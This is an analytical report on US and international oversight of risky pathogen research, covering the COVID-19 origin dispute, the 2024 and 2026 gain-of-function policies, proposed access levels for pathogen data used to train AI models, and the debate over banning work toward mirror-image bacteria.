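Doctors in Wuhan, China, reported the first known cases of COVID-19 in December 2019. The city had a market that sold live wild animals and is home to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, one of the world's leading coronavirus laboratories.

People who favour an animal origin point out that many of the earliest known patients lived or worked near the market, and that samples from its stalls contained both the virus and genetic material from animals that can catch it. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market. People who favour a laboratory accident point to the institute's work on related viruses and to China's refusal to share early records, though nobody has shown that the institute had the virus, or a close enough relative, before the outbreak. Even a laboratory accident might not have involved gain-of-function research, because a researcher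 could have caught a natural virus while collecting or growing it.

Official bodies disagree as well. In 2023 four US intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards an animal origin, with low confidence, while the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory origin. The CIA came to favour a laboratory origin in January 2025, also with low confidence, and that April the White House endorsed the laboratory-leak theory on its website. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the necessary data.

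The dispute affected American research policy because NIH had paid for some of the institute's work. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed new federal rules partly to concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan that manipulated bat viruses. Those viruses were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, so the studies do not explain the pandemic, but they raised the question of whether NIH had applied its own rules. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an account by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes an NIH committee's 2016 review of the proposal, during the funding pause. According to the group, members discussed stricter scrutiny but relied on assumptions and allowed the research to proceed.

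In 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one of the altered viruses had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and called this result unexpected. The pause had covered only what researchers could "reasonably anticipate", so it did not cover a genuinely unexpected result. Critics replied that the researchers should have expected it. Neither side can prove its case from the result alone, which is a good reason to write down expectations before an experiment starts.

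The case for tighter rules does not depend on where COVID-19 came from. Lipsitch and Inglesby published their estimate of the risk in 2014, and an animal origin would not lower it. But the pandemic showed how much damage a respiratory virus can do even if it kills only a small fraction of the people it infects.

### Boston University and the 2024 policy

NSABB began discussing reforms in January 2020, then put them aside so its members could work on the pandemic. Its draft proposals appeared in September 2022. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that the board wanted reviews to cover more than pathogens with high fatality rates. The board had also discussed software that might identify ways to make a pathogen spread faster.

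A month after the draft, researchers at Boston University announced an experiment meant to explain why the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus causes milder disease. Their altered virus killed 80% of the mice it infected, while Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all. Critics saw a dangerous gain of function relative to Omicron, while the university saw a loss relative to the original strain. Gryphon had the same problem in 2016, when its results depended on which natural strain it used as a benchmark. University officials also said the federal rules did not apply because the government had not funded the study, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

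NSABB finished its proposals in January 2023, and the White House issued a new policy in May 2024. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the policy's two categories. The first extended the DURC rules from 15 agents to more than 100 and from seven outcomes to nine. The second covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and lowered P3CO's threshold, so that a pathogen no longer had to be "highly virulent" if it was likely to spread widely and cause moderate to severe disease. This category also included turning a harmless organism into a pandemic threat.

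Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer than the old rules but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a more critical response from people who had to apply the policy, based on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the aims but found key terms undefined, and one said that the people responsible "literally don't know how to apply this". They expected two institutions with the same rules to reach different conclusions, but the policy did not take effect, so this was never tested.

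### The 2025 order

On 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The replacement was due by 2 September 2025 but came more than ten months late. The Congressional Research Service (2025) observed that, in the meantime, it was unclear whether the older policies still applied to research the 2024 policy would have covered. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding. In July 2026 the government was still leaving this to a working group, which was to explore possible laws and regulations.

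Funding agencies had to carry out the suspension before anyone had written detailed definitions. NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute. Tuberculosis is an odd target for a rule inspired by a pandemic because it spreads slowly and is usually treatable, though it kills more than a million people a year and a strain resistant to every drug would be a serious threat. Some of the paused antibody research had no direct connection to a pathogen.

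Science-Based Medicine describes a more obvious mistake, in which NIH treated bacteria's resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin as a dangerous new function. Biologists routinely give bacteria this resistance so they can tell which ones they have successfully modified, and antibiotics that doctors actually use still kill them. Officials who look only for a "gain" of function will find one in much of ordinary biology.

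### What the 2026 policy covers

The US policy, dated 20 July 2026 and published eight days later, replaces P3CO and all the DURC policies with one system of four categories.

| Category | Test | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| DGOF research | Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could have significant negative societal consequences | Prohibited |
| Potential DGOF research | Could potentially result in one of the same outcomes, with the same possible consequences | Allowed after independent review |
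| Research involving countries or entities of concern | Takes place in a country of concern, or elsewhere abroad under an institution or individual of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky foreign research | Could reasonably threaten health, safety or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after an assessment of the threat and the institution |

The seven outcomes are nearly the same as in 2012 but now include mirror organisms. The bigger change is that they apply to any *biological agent* rather than only to those on a list. The term covers microorganisms, infectious material and toxins that can harm people, animals, plants or any other living thing, or spoil food or equipment. Read literally, it includes viruses that infect only bacteria.

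This closes a gap, since experimenters can make an unlisted organism dangerous. But harmless projects are now excluded mainly by the condition about societal consequences. Examples of such consequences include an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals and trade losses in an important farm product. Information hazards count too, so a project could meet the condition because of what it publishes. Because the condition requires only that research "could" have such consequences, with no minimum probability, a reviewer willing to speculate can connect many microbes with a disaster.

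The 2012 policy also excused work that disrupted immunity or a vaccine's effectiveness if there was a clinical or agricultural justification. The 2026 policy replaces that exception with a footnote directing readers to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. This is hard to reconcile with an outright ban. The weighing only has a purpose if a large enough benefit can keep a project out of the prohibited category, and in that case the ban is partly a risk-benefit assessment.

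The limits on foreign research follow more directly from the dispute over Wuhan. Officials must publish a list of entities of concern and update it at least once a year. For work elsewhere, the head of the funding agency must ensure that the foreign institution meets American safety standards. This prevents US money from supporting work that would be unacceptable at home. But NIH also loses information when it stops funding a foreign lab, because grants gave it some right to ask questions. NIH knew about the sicker mice in Wuhan because a grantee had to report on the project.

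### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose an investigator wants to know why a common animal virus infects some species and not others. She plans to compare 30 altered variants. Some might infect a species that the natural virus doesn't, which would be a change of host range, one of the seven outcomes.

Before applying for a grant, a researcher studying a virus must declare in writing whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research. If she seeks a variant with a wider range, the project is DGOF however unlikely she is to succeed, provided the consequences could be serious enough. If she only wants to understand the virus, the classification depends on how likely the work is to produce such a variant. Under the policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely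 don't count. Presumably "could potentially" means the same. The policy doesn't define "substantial risk", so she can tell roughly when a project needs review but not when it is prohibited.

Suppose she thinks each variant has a 1% chance of infecting the new species. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the 30 will do so is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. She might reasonably consider 1% non-trivial and declare potential DGOF. A reviewer who accepts her estimate but considers the project as a whole might call 26% a substantial risk, which would make the project ineligible. "Risk" can also include severity, so another reviewer might call even 1% substantial if the variant could start a pandemic.

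She declares potential DGOF. Her university's review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest, then works with her on an initial risk-benefit analysis. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate. Some universities already have such committees. UNT Health in Texas approved its *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026) in January. The charter sets up the review entity within the existing biosafety committee but excludes that committee's members from the local community. The July policy encourages universities to include them.

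The funding agency checks her declaration and looks for risks that she and the university missed. If it wants to fund the project, she and the committee must write a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan must change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place. She might drop the variants most likely to infect a new species, or use a weakened strain to answer the same question.

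The papers then go to the independent third-party review body, a single board for the whole government. It should normally reply within 90 days, or within 30 for a declared emergency or a project critical to national security. The board includes officials and outside experts, in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. It must make sure that the project is not DGOF, but its recommendation must also take account of the risk-benefit assessment. The plan for reducing risks is also confusingly defined as "not a plan on how to allow for" DGOF or potential DGOF research. Taken literally, this would require the researcher to redesign the work until it no longer needed this review, but it is more likely that the drafting is careless.

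The agency makes the final decision. If it funds her, the university committee checks the plan at least once a year. If a variant unexpectedly infects the new species, and the work may now be DGOF, she must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

Under P3CO, the funding agency controlled which projects anyone else saw, which was one of the policy's main weaknesses. The procedure addresses this by requiring agencies to now give the board the declarations on borderline projects, including those in which the investigator denied any risk. The board must publish an annual account of its recommendations but can withhold sensitive details. The procedure may not handle surprises any better, because an investigator who honestly expects nothing dangerous still skips the review, and the 24-hour rule applies only after the organism exists.

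### Penalties and audits

The board may randomly audit up to 25% of negative declarations each year, but it could also audit none. Even at the full rate, three out of four false declarations would go unaudited. If researchers filed 40,000 negative declarations in a year, auditing a quarter would mean 10,000 audits, or about 40 every working day. The board also has to judge each difficult case within 90 days, so it would probably have to audit far fewer declarations or examine them superficially.

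The penalties are severe enough to matter even when audits are rare. An institution or investigator can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The agency can also treat one researcher's violation as the employer's. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, notes that recipients have to accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which exposes them to lawsuits under the False Claims Act. This law allows the government to recover money obtained through false statements.

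The sanctions for a deliberate lie, which deserves a heavy penalty, can also apply to a "failure to recognize" unanticipated DGOF research, which could be an honest mistake. Cautious investigators might declare too much and overwhelm the board, or choose a safer subject. Some avoidance is desirable, especially if investigators are only curious and have other interesting questions to study, but it is harmful when public health needs the research they avoid.

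### What exists so far

Counting from 20 July, the agencies had until 18 October 2026 to set up the review board. The policy gives two deadlines for guidance. Its opening section gives agencies 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue implementation guidance, while a later section gives them 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. The 180-day limit may be for the agencies' own procedures, but the policy does not explain the difference. NIH adopted the 120-day deadline in its notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

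As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of the board or the guidance. Universities, meanwhile, have until 16 January to set up their committees, appoint the responsible official and prepare annual training.

The delay prolongs the 2025 suspension, which continues until both the board and the guidance exist. NIH confirmed in July that projects it had flagged as potentially dangerous would remain paused. A researcher with a borderline project can't yet get the review that the policy provides for. The 2014 pause also ran more than two years past its schedule. Such delays make it harder for scientists to trust that the next halt will be temporary.

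### Reactions to the ban

ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, supports oversight but criticized the ban's definitions as broad, its penalty as high and its distinction between DGOF and potential DGOF as ambiguous (ASM, 2026). It also expected the ban to weaken preparation for outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Scientists for Science had said much the same in 2014.

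Lipsitch's reaction is more telling, because he had campaigned for stricter rules for over a decade and had cautiously supported the 2025 order. He said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought that the government intended to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research. The policy's text does not establish that intention, but vague definitions and heavy penalties could discourage this research anyway.

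Supporters see the ban's breadth as an advantage. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the end of funding for experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's and for recreating the 1918 virus. He also approved of reviewing borderline work case by case, because no list can cover everything researchers might try. The Defender's *Trump Bans Most But Not All ‘Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research’* quotes Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who described the new safeguards as "clear" and "enforceable". The safeguards are enforceable, but it is hard to call them clear because "substantial risk" is undefined.

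In August 2026 the epidemiologist Ian Lipkin and the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff defended gain-of-function research in the *Baltimore Sun* as essential for detecting, preventing and treating pandemic diseases. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, accused them of confusing it with dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, and asked for a single example in which DGOF research had helped to develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. One possible answer is the work on laboratory animals for coronavirus vaccine tests, which Gryphon had found critical. Adapting a virus to a new animal changes its host range, so such a study might be DGOF under the new policy. Wain-Hobson could reply that the study would not endanger society and so does not meet the policy's other criterion, but the boundary between DGOF and other gain-of-function research is undefined.

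### Fifteen papers out of 20,099

Godbold's team collected 20,099 papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract to find out how much research the dispute is about. Nearly three quarters concerned mutations in human genes, in fields such as cancer research, and mentioned no microbe. Software and human readers narrowed the rest to 145 papers that appeared dangerous, of which 59 were reviews or commentaries. Of the 86 papers with experiments, 47 were about drug resistance and 39 about other harmful traits. The team concluded that only 15 of the 39 met at least one of the seven federal criteria, or about one in 1,340 of all the papers collected.

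This is good evidence that "gain of function" is a poor name for the problem. A rule or search based on the phrase would mostly catch harmless genetics. It also offers some reassurance to anyone who thinks thousands of laboratories are making new pandemic viruses. In 2023, a workshop of scientists with differing views also concluded that research of concern makes up a very small fraction of biology (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023, *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*).

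The count of 15 dangerous studies may be too low, because most researchers who do such work don't use the phrase "gain of function." Godbold's team separately found 62 papers in which a gene from one microbe gave another a harmful trait. Most of these met the criteria, but only 12 had the phrase in the title or abstract. The filters may also have missed some papers.

The total of 15 also excludes the 47 papers on drug resistance, although resistance to useful treatments is one of the seven criteria. Most of these papers studied resistance in natural strains, which is a fair reason to leave them out, but in a few the researchers had produced the resistance themselves. Including all 47 would make the share four times as large, though still only about 0.3%. The count came out a month before the 2026 policy and used the older criteria without the list of 15 agents. It also did not systematically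 apply the condition about societal consequences. Some of the 15 papers would probably fail that condition, since none of the viruses or bacteria they studied was on the government's list of especially dangerous pathogens.

A smaller exercise by the same team is a better guide to how the policy will work. Three specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, judged 22 virus papers that looked like gain-of-function work. They agreed that nine were dangerous and six were not, and split on the other seven. One paper appears in the results twice, once with a unanimous vote and once with a split one. All 22 papers appeared to involve moving a worrying gene from one virus to another, so specialists would probably agree more often about ordinary proposals. But these specialists could read the finished papers, while an investigator has to predict the result and faces penalties for getting it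 wrong. Before it punishes anyone for a mistaken declaration, the government could publish worked examples of the kind these specialists discussed.

### Computer designs and pathogen data

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves an entity of concern. The ban and the review apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed organism. A White House group is to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

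A computer model can't infect anyone, and Lipsitch and Galvani had recommended such models as a safer alternative to experiments. If the exemption leads researchers to replace risky experiments with calculations, it will improve biosafety. It does less for biosecurity, because a published design is an information hazard that someone outside the federal system could use to build the organism. The exemption treats a design as harmless until its author seeks funding to build it. Wain-Hobson, usually a severe critic of risky virology, had no objection.

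*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) to control the data from which AI models learn about viruses. The paper cites early evidence that such control could work. The biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 performed worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left certain viral data out of training. Further training on the missing kind of data made Evo 2 better at these tasks, so leaving such data out protects the public only while the data are hard to obtain.

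| Level | What the data could teach an AI model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing in the higher levels; this is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
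| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses from families likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | How variants from families with human pandemic potential become more dangerous than natural strains | Screening before access |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a *trusted research environment*. They would run their programs on a secure computer that holds the data and could take away only results that had passed a check. NSABB had nothing comparable for the bird flu papers in 2012. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, but systems for training large AI models would need far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for them.

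An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would cover any scientist's new data, whoever funded it. Researchers would be guaranteed decisions by a deadline and could appeal them. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize older policies for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated", yet their own levels classify data by what is "reasonably anticipated" to help an AI model learn. They expect the board to turn this into objective rules, such as quantities of data and lists of virus families, which would bring back the sort of list that the July policy abandoned.

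The scheme has two other weaknesses. It would not restrict data that are already public. It also assumes that models need laboratory measurements of what viruses do, but some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will thrive. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they will have to revise the levels if sequences turn out to be enough.

### Research without federal money

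The July policy is a condition of funding, not a general law. An institution that receives federal life-science money must evaluate all its research, including privately funded projects, and report any DGOF or potential DGOF work to its main federal funder every year, but it doesn't have to stop a privately funded project. Boston University would have to consider whether a study like the one in 2022 was reportable, but could still carry it out if no federal money was involved. The government only "strongly" encourages similar oversight at companies and foundations that take no federal money, and warns that ignoring this may affect later applications. The policy states that a complete ban would require Congress to act.

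Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told a Senate committee that the American system was arguably the most rigorous in the world and that many other governments drew on it. That may be true of the research it covers, but some countries regulate more research. Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act requires a licence for most laboratory work with organisms that make people ill, whether it is publicly or privately funded, and violators can face fines or prison. Applicants who plan to do research must explain how they will manage biosafety and biosecurity risks. The United States now bans a whole category of experiments for its grantees, and Canada has no equivalent ban.

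## Mirror life: stopping a line of basic research before it succeeds

The US policy of July 2026 also bars federal money for creating *mirror organisms*, which nobody yet knows how to make. Scientists had asked for such a ban. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) called for an end to a line of basic research that several of its 38 signatories had once hoped to complete. The signatories wanted to stop at least a decade before anyone could succeed, and to resume only if compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. The biologists who met at Asilomar, by contrast, had paused experiments that laboratories could already do, and they expected to resume them soon.

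### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove, which have the same parts but don't fit the same hand. Chemists call this property *chirality*, and Louis Pasteur demonstrated it in 1848. Living things overwhelmingly use one form of each molecule. Their proteins consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, and their DNA and RNA contain "right-handed" building blocks.

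Handedness matters because the molecules in a cell have to fit together. For example, people can taste left-handed glucose but cannot digest it. Inventors once patented it as a calorie-free sweetener, but it cost too much to make, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by scientists at the National University of Singapore.

In a mirror organism, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once. But mirror molecules interact with each other just as ordinary ones do, so a mirror bacterium should function like its natural counterpart if it had nutrients it could use. Nobody knows why life uses one set of molecules rather than the other.

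### The appeal of a mirror cell

Ting Zhu, a leading researcher on mirror-image molecules, told the journalist Mark Peplow in 2018 that he worked on them first of all because "it is scientifically interesting". All known organisms share the same basic chemistry, so biologists have only one kind of life to study. A mirror system would be independent of it. Zhu also hoped to learn about the origin of life and find new ways to design drugs.

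Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute build synthetic cells to find out how life works. They started working on a mirror cell around 2018. Adamala and Glass explain in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they thought it would let biologists study a living cell with much less contamination from other organisms. It might also make mirror drugs, which the body is slow to break down. Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that the chemist Richard Payne had called mirror life "one of the ultimate applications" of synthetic mirror proteins.

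It is less clear how much a mirror cell would teach scientists. If it copied a natural bacterium and worked as chemists expect, it would mostly confirm what they already believe. It would not explain how life came to use molecules of one handedness billions of years ago. Building one would still be a remarkable achievement, which was probably a large part of the attraction.

In 2019 the US National Science Foundation funded some of the early work through two grants to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale University, worth nearly $4 million together. The stated aim was "to design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). The European Union and China had also expressed interest, but the service could not verify how much they had spent. Creating mirror life within a decade would take an effort like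 the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion, about a thousand times the value of the two grants.

The word "safely" in the stated aim shows that the applicants had thought about risk. But the DURC rules of the time covered only 15 listed agents, so they did not require anyone to review an organism that did not exist.

### How the researchers changed their minds

Synthetic biologists became less enthusiastic about mirror bacteria when they discussed the idea with scientists in other fields, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. Adamala gave up work on a mirror cell in 2023, the year before the public warning.

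Two other signatories, Neal Devaraj of San Diego and Farren Isaacs of Yale, had been meeting about four times a year with a philosopher, a social ethicist and a bioethicist to discuss the ethics of mirror molecules. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) recall in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* that the five of them had not specifically considered at these meetings whether anyone should make mirror bacteria. Then in 2024 Devaraj and Isaacs were invited to join the larger group that wrote the warning.

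This group included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and biosecurity experts, as well as people who wanted to build mirror cells. At first, most doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. The ethics group had been conscientious, but it had no immunologists.

The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit, supports the continuing discussions, and eleven of the signatories make up its advisory committee. The Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* (2024) records a grant of $30,000 for "scientist-led dialogues" on the threat from mirror bacteria. The money came from the foundation's Matter-to-Life programme, which funds basic research on how living things differ from lifeless matter, the kind of question that had made mirror life an attractive goal. Scientists therefore began to reconsider that goal with a small part of a budget meant for such research.

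### What the warning showed and what it inferred

Immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or attack a mirror bacterium. Outside the body, viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it, and many organisms that eat bacteria might leave it alone. It could not digest many natural nutrients, so it would have less food than its competitors, but some nutrients have no handedness. If it could live on these, it might spread like an invasive species without predators and infect people, animals and plants.

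Only the first of the claims below rests on direct experiments.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Mirror proteins provoke weak immune responses | Experiments with isolated proteins, which immune cells had trouble processing and which did not reliably lead to antibodies |
| Viruses that kill bacteria could not infect mirror ones | Inference from the way these viruses depend on the molecules of their hosts |
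| Mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in many species | Inference from the protein experiments and from general immunology, with less evidence for plants and invertebrates |
| They could survive outside a laboratory | Inference from the nutrients that natural bacteria can use |
| They could spread worldwide and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species | Inference from all of the above, as a scenario the group "cannot rule out" |

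Each inference is plausible, but the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reported that Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones and that the warning was premature. Other scientists have suggested that immune systems might recognize some mirror molecules.

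Making a mirror bacterium to see what happens would be dangerous, but researchers can test parts of the argument more safely, for example by studying how immune cells respond to mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues recommended considering such work, as long as it did not produce mirror bacteria or their key components.

They gave no probability for the worst case, but their conclusion does not depend on a high one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in five chance that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections, the same chance that they could then survive outdoors, and the same chance that they would then spread worldwide. The chance of all three is 1 in 125, or 0.8%. If mirror bacteria offered little benefit, that would be far too high a risk of an irreversible disaster.

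The group also doubted that precautions would be enough. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a substance not found in nature, but the bacterium might evolve to live without it, someone might make a mistake, or another laboratory might remove the safeguard. New drugs might protect some patients, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal. The argument against relying on containment is stronger here than for influenza, because influenza outbreaks eventually end.

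Publishing the warning also created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because anyone looking for a weapon could learn from it that mirror bacteria might be one. But scientists had already announced the goal openly, and the group could not have secretly persuaded funders around the world to abandon it. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a July 2026 RAND report, similarly calls secrecy infeasible and destabilizing, since materials and expertise are available in many countries.

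### Responses in 2025 and 2026

Adamala and colleagues asked funders to state that they would not support research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several American funders did so, and some said that the synthetic biology they fund should avoid enabling it. The Sloan Foundation refuses to fund the creation of mirror organisms, and Renaissance Philanthropy, another American nonprofit, published its reasons for the same decision in November 2025. The J. Craig Venter Institute, where Glass works, also publicly opposed creating them. In *Risks of mirror bacteria*, the institute describes interest in mirror bacteria as "currently academic" and says it can think of no beneficial use that would offset the risks.

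At the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025, 96 biotechnology experts signed a statement agreeing with the warning. That June, participants at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris largely agreed that nobody should create mirror life. More than 125 people attended another meeting that year, which Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, organized with help from an NIH grant. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that the participants discussed how governance might develop alongside the science rather than whether such work should ever take place.

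The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records what speakers said at a US workshop on 29 and 30 September 2025, and is not a consensus report. Several speakers saw large benefits and few risks in mirror molecules, but they disagreed about self-replicating mirror cells. One committee member noted a lack of significant evidence for assessing the threat, and another wanted a research programme to narrow the disagreement between experts.

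International bodies have gone further. In a 2025 report, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms, although the committee is advisory and cannot bind member states. In February 2026, Chinese and American policy organizations issued a joint statement that such organisms should never exist. In March, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and those of mirror molecules low. Its brief, summarized in *Mirror Life*, proposes a global forum to agree on red lines well before anyone can make a mirror organism.

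These endorsements show that the warning persuaded many people, but they add little evidence about the risk. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund requested the National Academies workshop and helped pay for the Arizona and Nevada meeting, so some discussions were not independent of the people who had issued the warning.

The American ban is the firmest response so far, but it restricts only federal funding. A footnote in the US government policy places "creation of mirror organisms" under the first of the policy's seven dangerous outcomes. The Straits Times noted in autumn 2026 that no binding global prohibition existed, even after another international meeting in Singapore that September.

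### Whole organisms or mirror ribosomes

Scientists who agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria still disagree about which earlier steps to forbid. Adamala and colleagues wanted to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient for a cell. They recommended no new restrictions on mirror-molecule chemistry for other purposes and wanted most synthetic-cell research to continue.

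Evans and colleagues, who include two of the signatories, thought this left too much undecided. Readers might conclude that all research is acceptable until making a mirror bacterium becomes almost trivial, or that any research that could ever contribute to one should stop, including much of biochemistry. Evans and colleagues proposed a series of barriers at which scientists and the public would stop and reconsider.

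They think a good barrier is easy to recognize and has some moral or scientific meaning. One example is the line between changing genes in a patient's body and changing genes that children will inherit, which has held for about 50 years. A line between "serious" and other diseases is much weaker, because people can keep stretching "serious" to cover more conditions.

Evans and colleagues suggest that the most promising step to prohibit for now is building a mirror *ribosome*. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that make proteins, and a mirror version would make mirror proteins. Evans and colleagues argue that a mirror cell could not live without one, so research on other mirror components could proceed more freely if nobody built it. Researchers would also know whether they had built one. A ban on a step closer to a finished organism would be harder to defend, because scientists and companies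 would already have invested in reaching it.

But people also want a mirror ribosome. Zhu, now at Westlake University in China, is trying to build one and hopes that mirror enzymes might break down plastics, according to Smithsonian magazine. Mirror proteins might also make longer-lasting medicines. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, as saying that "we should not restrict research too early". Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, describes an urgent need to bridge the divergent views.

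Supporters of restrictions reply that chemists can already make useful mirror molecules without a cell or a ribosome. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one. The Venter Institute believes that chemical synthesis can meet any medical need for mirror proteins and nucleic acids. This reply is convincing for the small molecules in use today but weaker for large proteins, which are still difficult to make chemically and which a mirror ribosome might one day produce in quantity. A ban on mirror ribosomes would therefore sacrifice little at present but might delay some future drugs and materials, while a ban on whole mirror organisms would sacrifice much less.

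How much a ban on mirror ribosomes would achieve depends on how hard it is to get from a mirror ribosome to a living mirror cell, and speakers at the National Academies workshop disagreed about this. Ellington, who had thought the 2024 alarm premature, said that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Another speaker expected significant technical hurdles after the ribosome. If so, society could allow the ribosome and stop at a later step, but if the remaining steps are easy, the ribosome may be the last safe place to stop.

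*A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply to Evans and colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that people who intend harm would not stop to deliberate at any barrier. It favours an earlier line, because legitimate research up to the line also helps people who mean to cross it. Adamala and colleagues had wanted to leave several difficult, expensive and slow steps in the way of anyone who tried to make a mirror bacterium, and a line at the last moment would leave none. In GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), however, Gérard Escher, a science-diplomacy adviser, argued for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping global rules. An early line can still be narrow if it restricts only one component, such as the ribosome.

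The American policy does not mention mirror ribosomes or any other intermediate step. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it "seeks" a prohibited outcome, so the policy probably bars funding for a mirror ribosome when a researcher wants it for a mirror organism, but may allow the same ribosome for making drugs. The review for borderline projects may not help much. It applies when experts see a non-trivial likelihood of the outcome, and while mirror life is a decade away, hardly any single project will meet that threshold. Many projects could each avoid review and together make a mirror organism feasible.

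### Why agreement was easier

Very few laboratories were interested in mirror life, and by 2025 the signatories believed that nobody was actively pursuing it. The small number matters because a single success could harm everyone, as with the neutron measurements of 1939. This is the unilateralist's curse: if two laboratories each had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a mirror bacterium safe, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one went ahead, but with twenty laboratories the chance would be 64%. The UN board warned that continued progress could make the work cheaper and simpler, so more people could attempt it. That may make an agreement to avoid the work much harder to keep.

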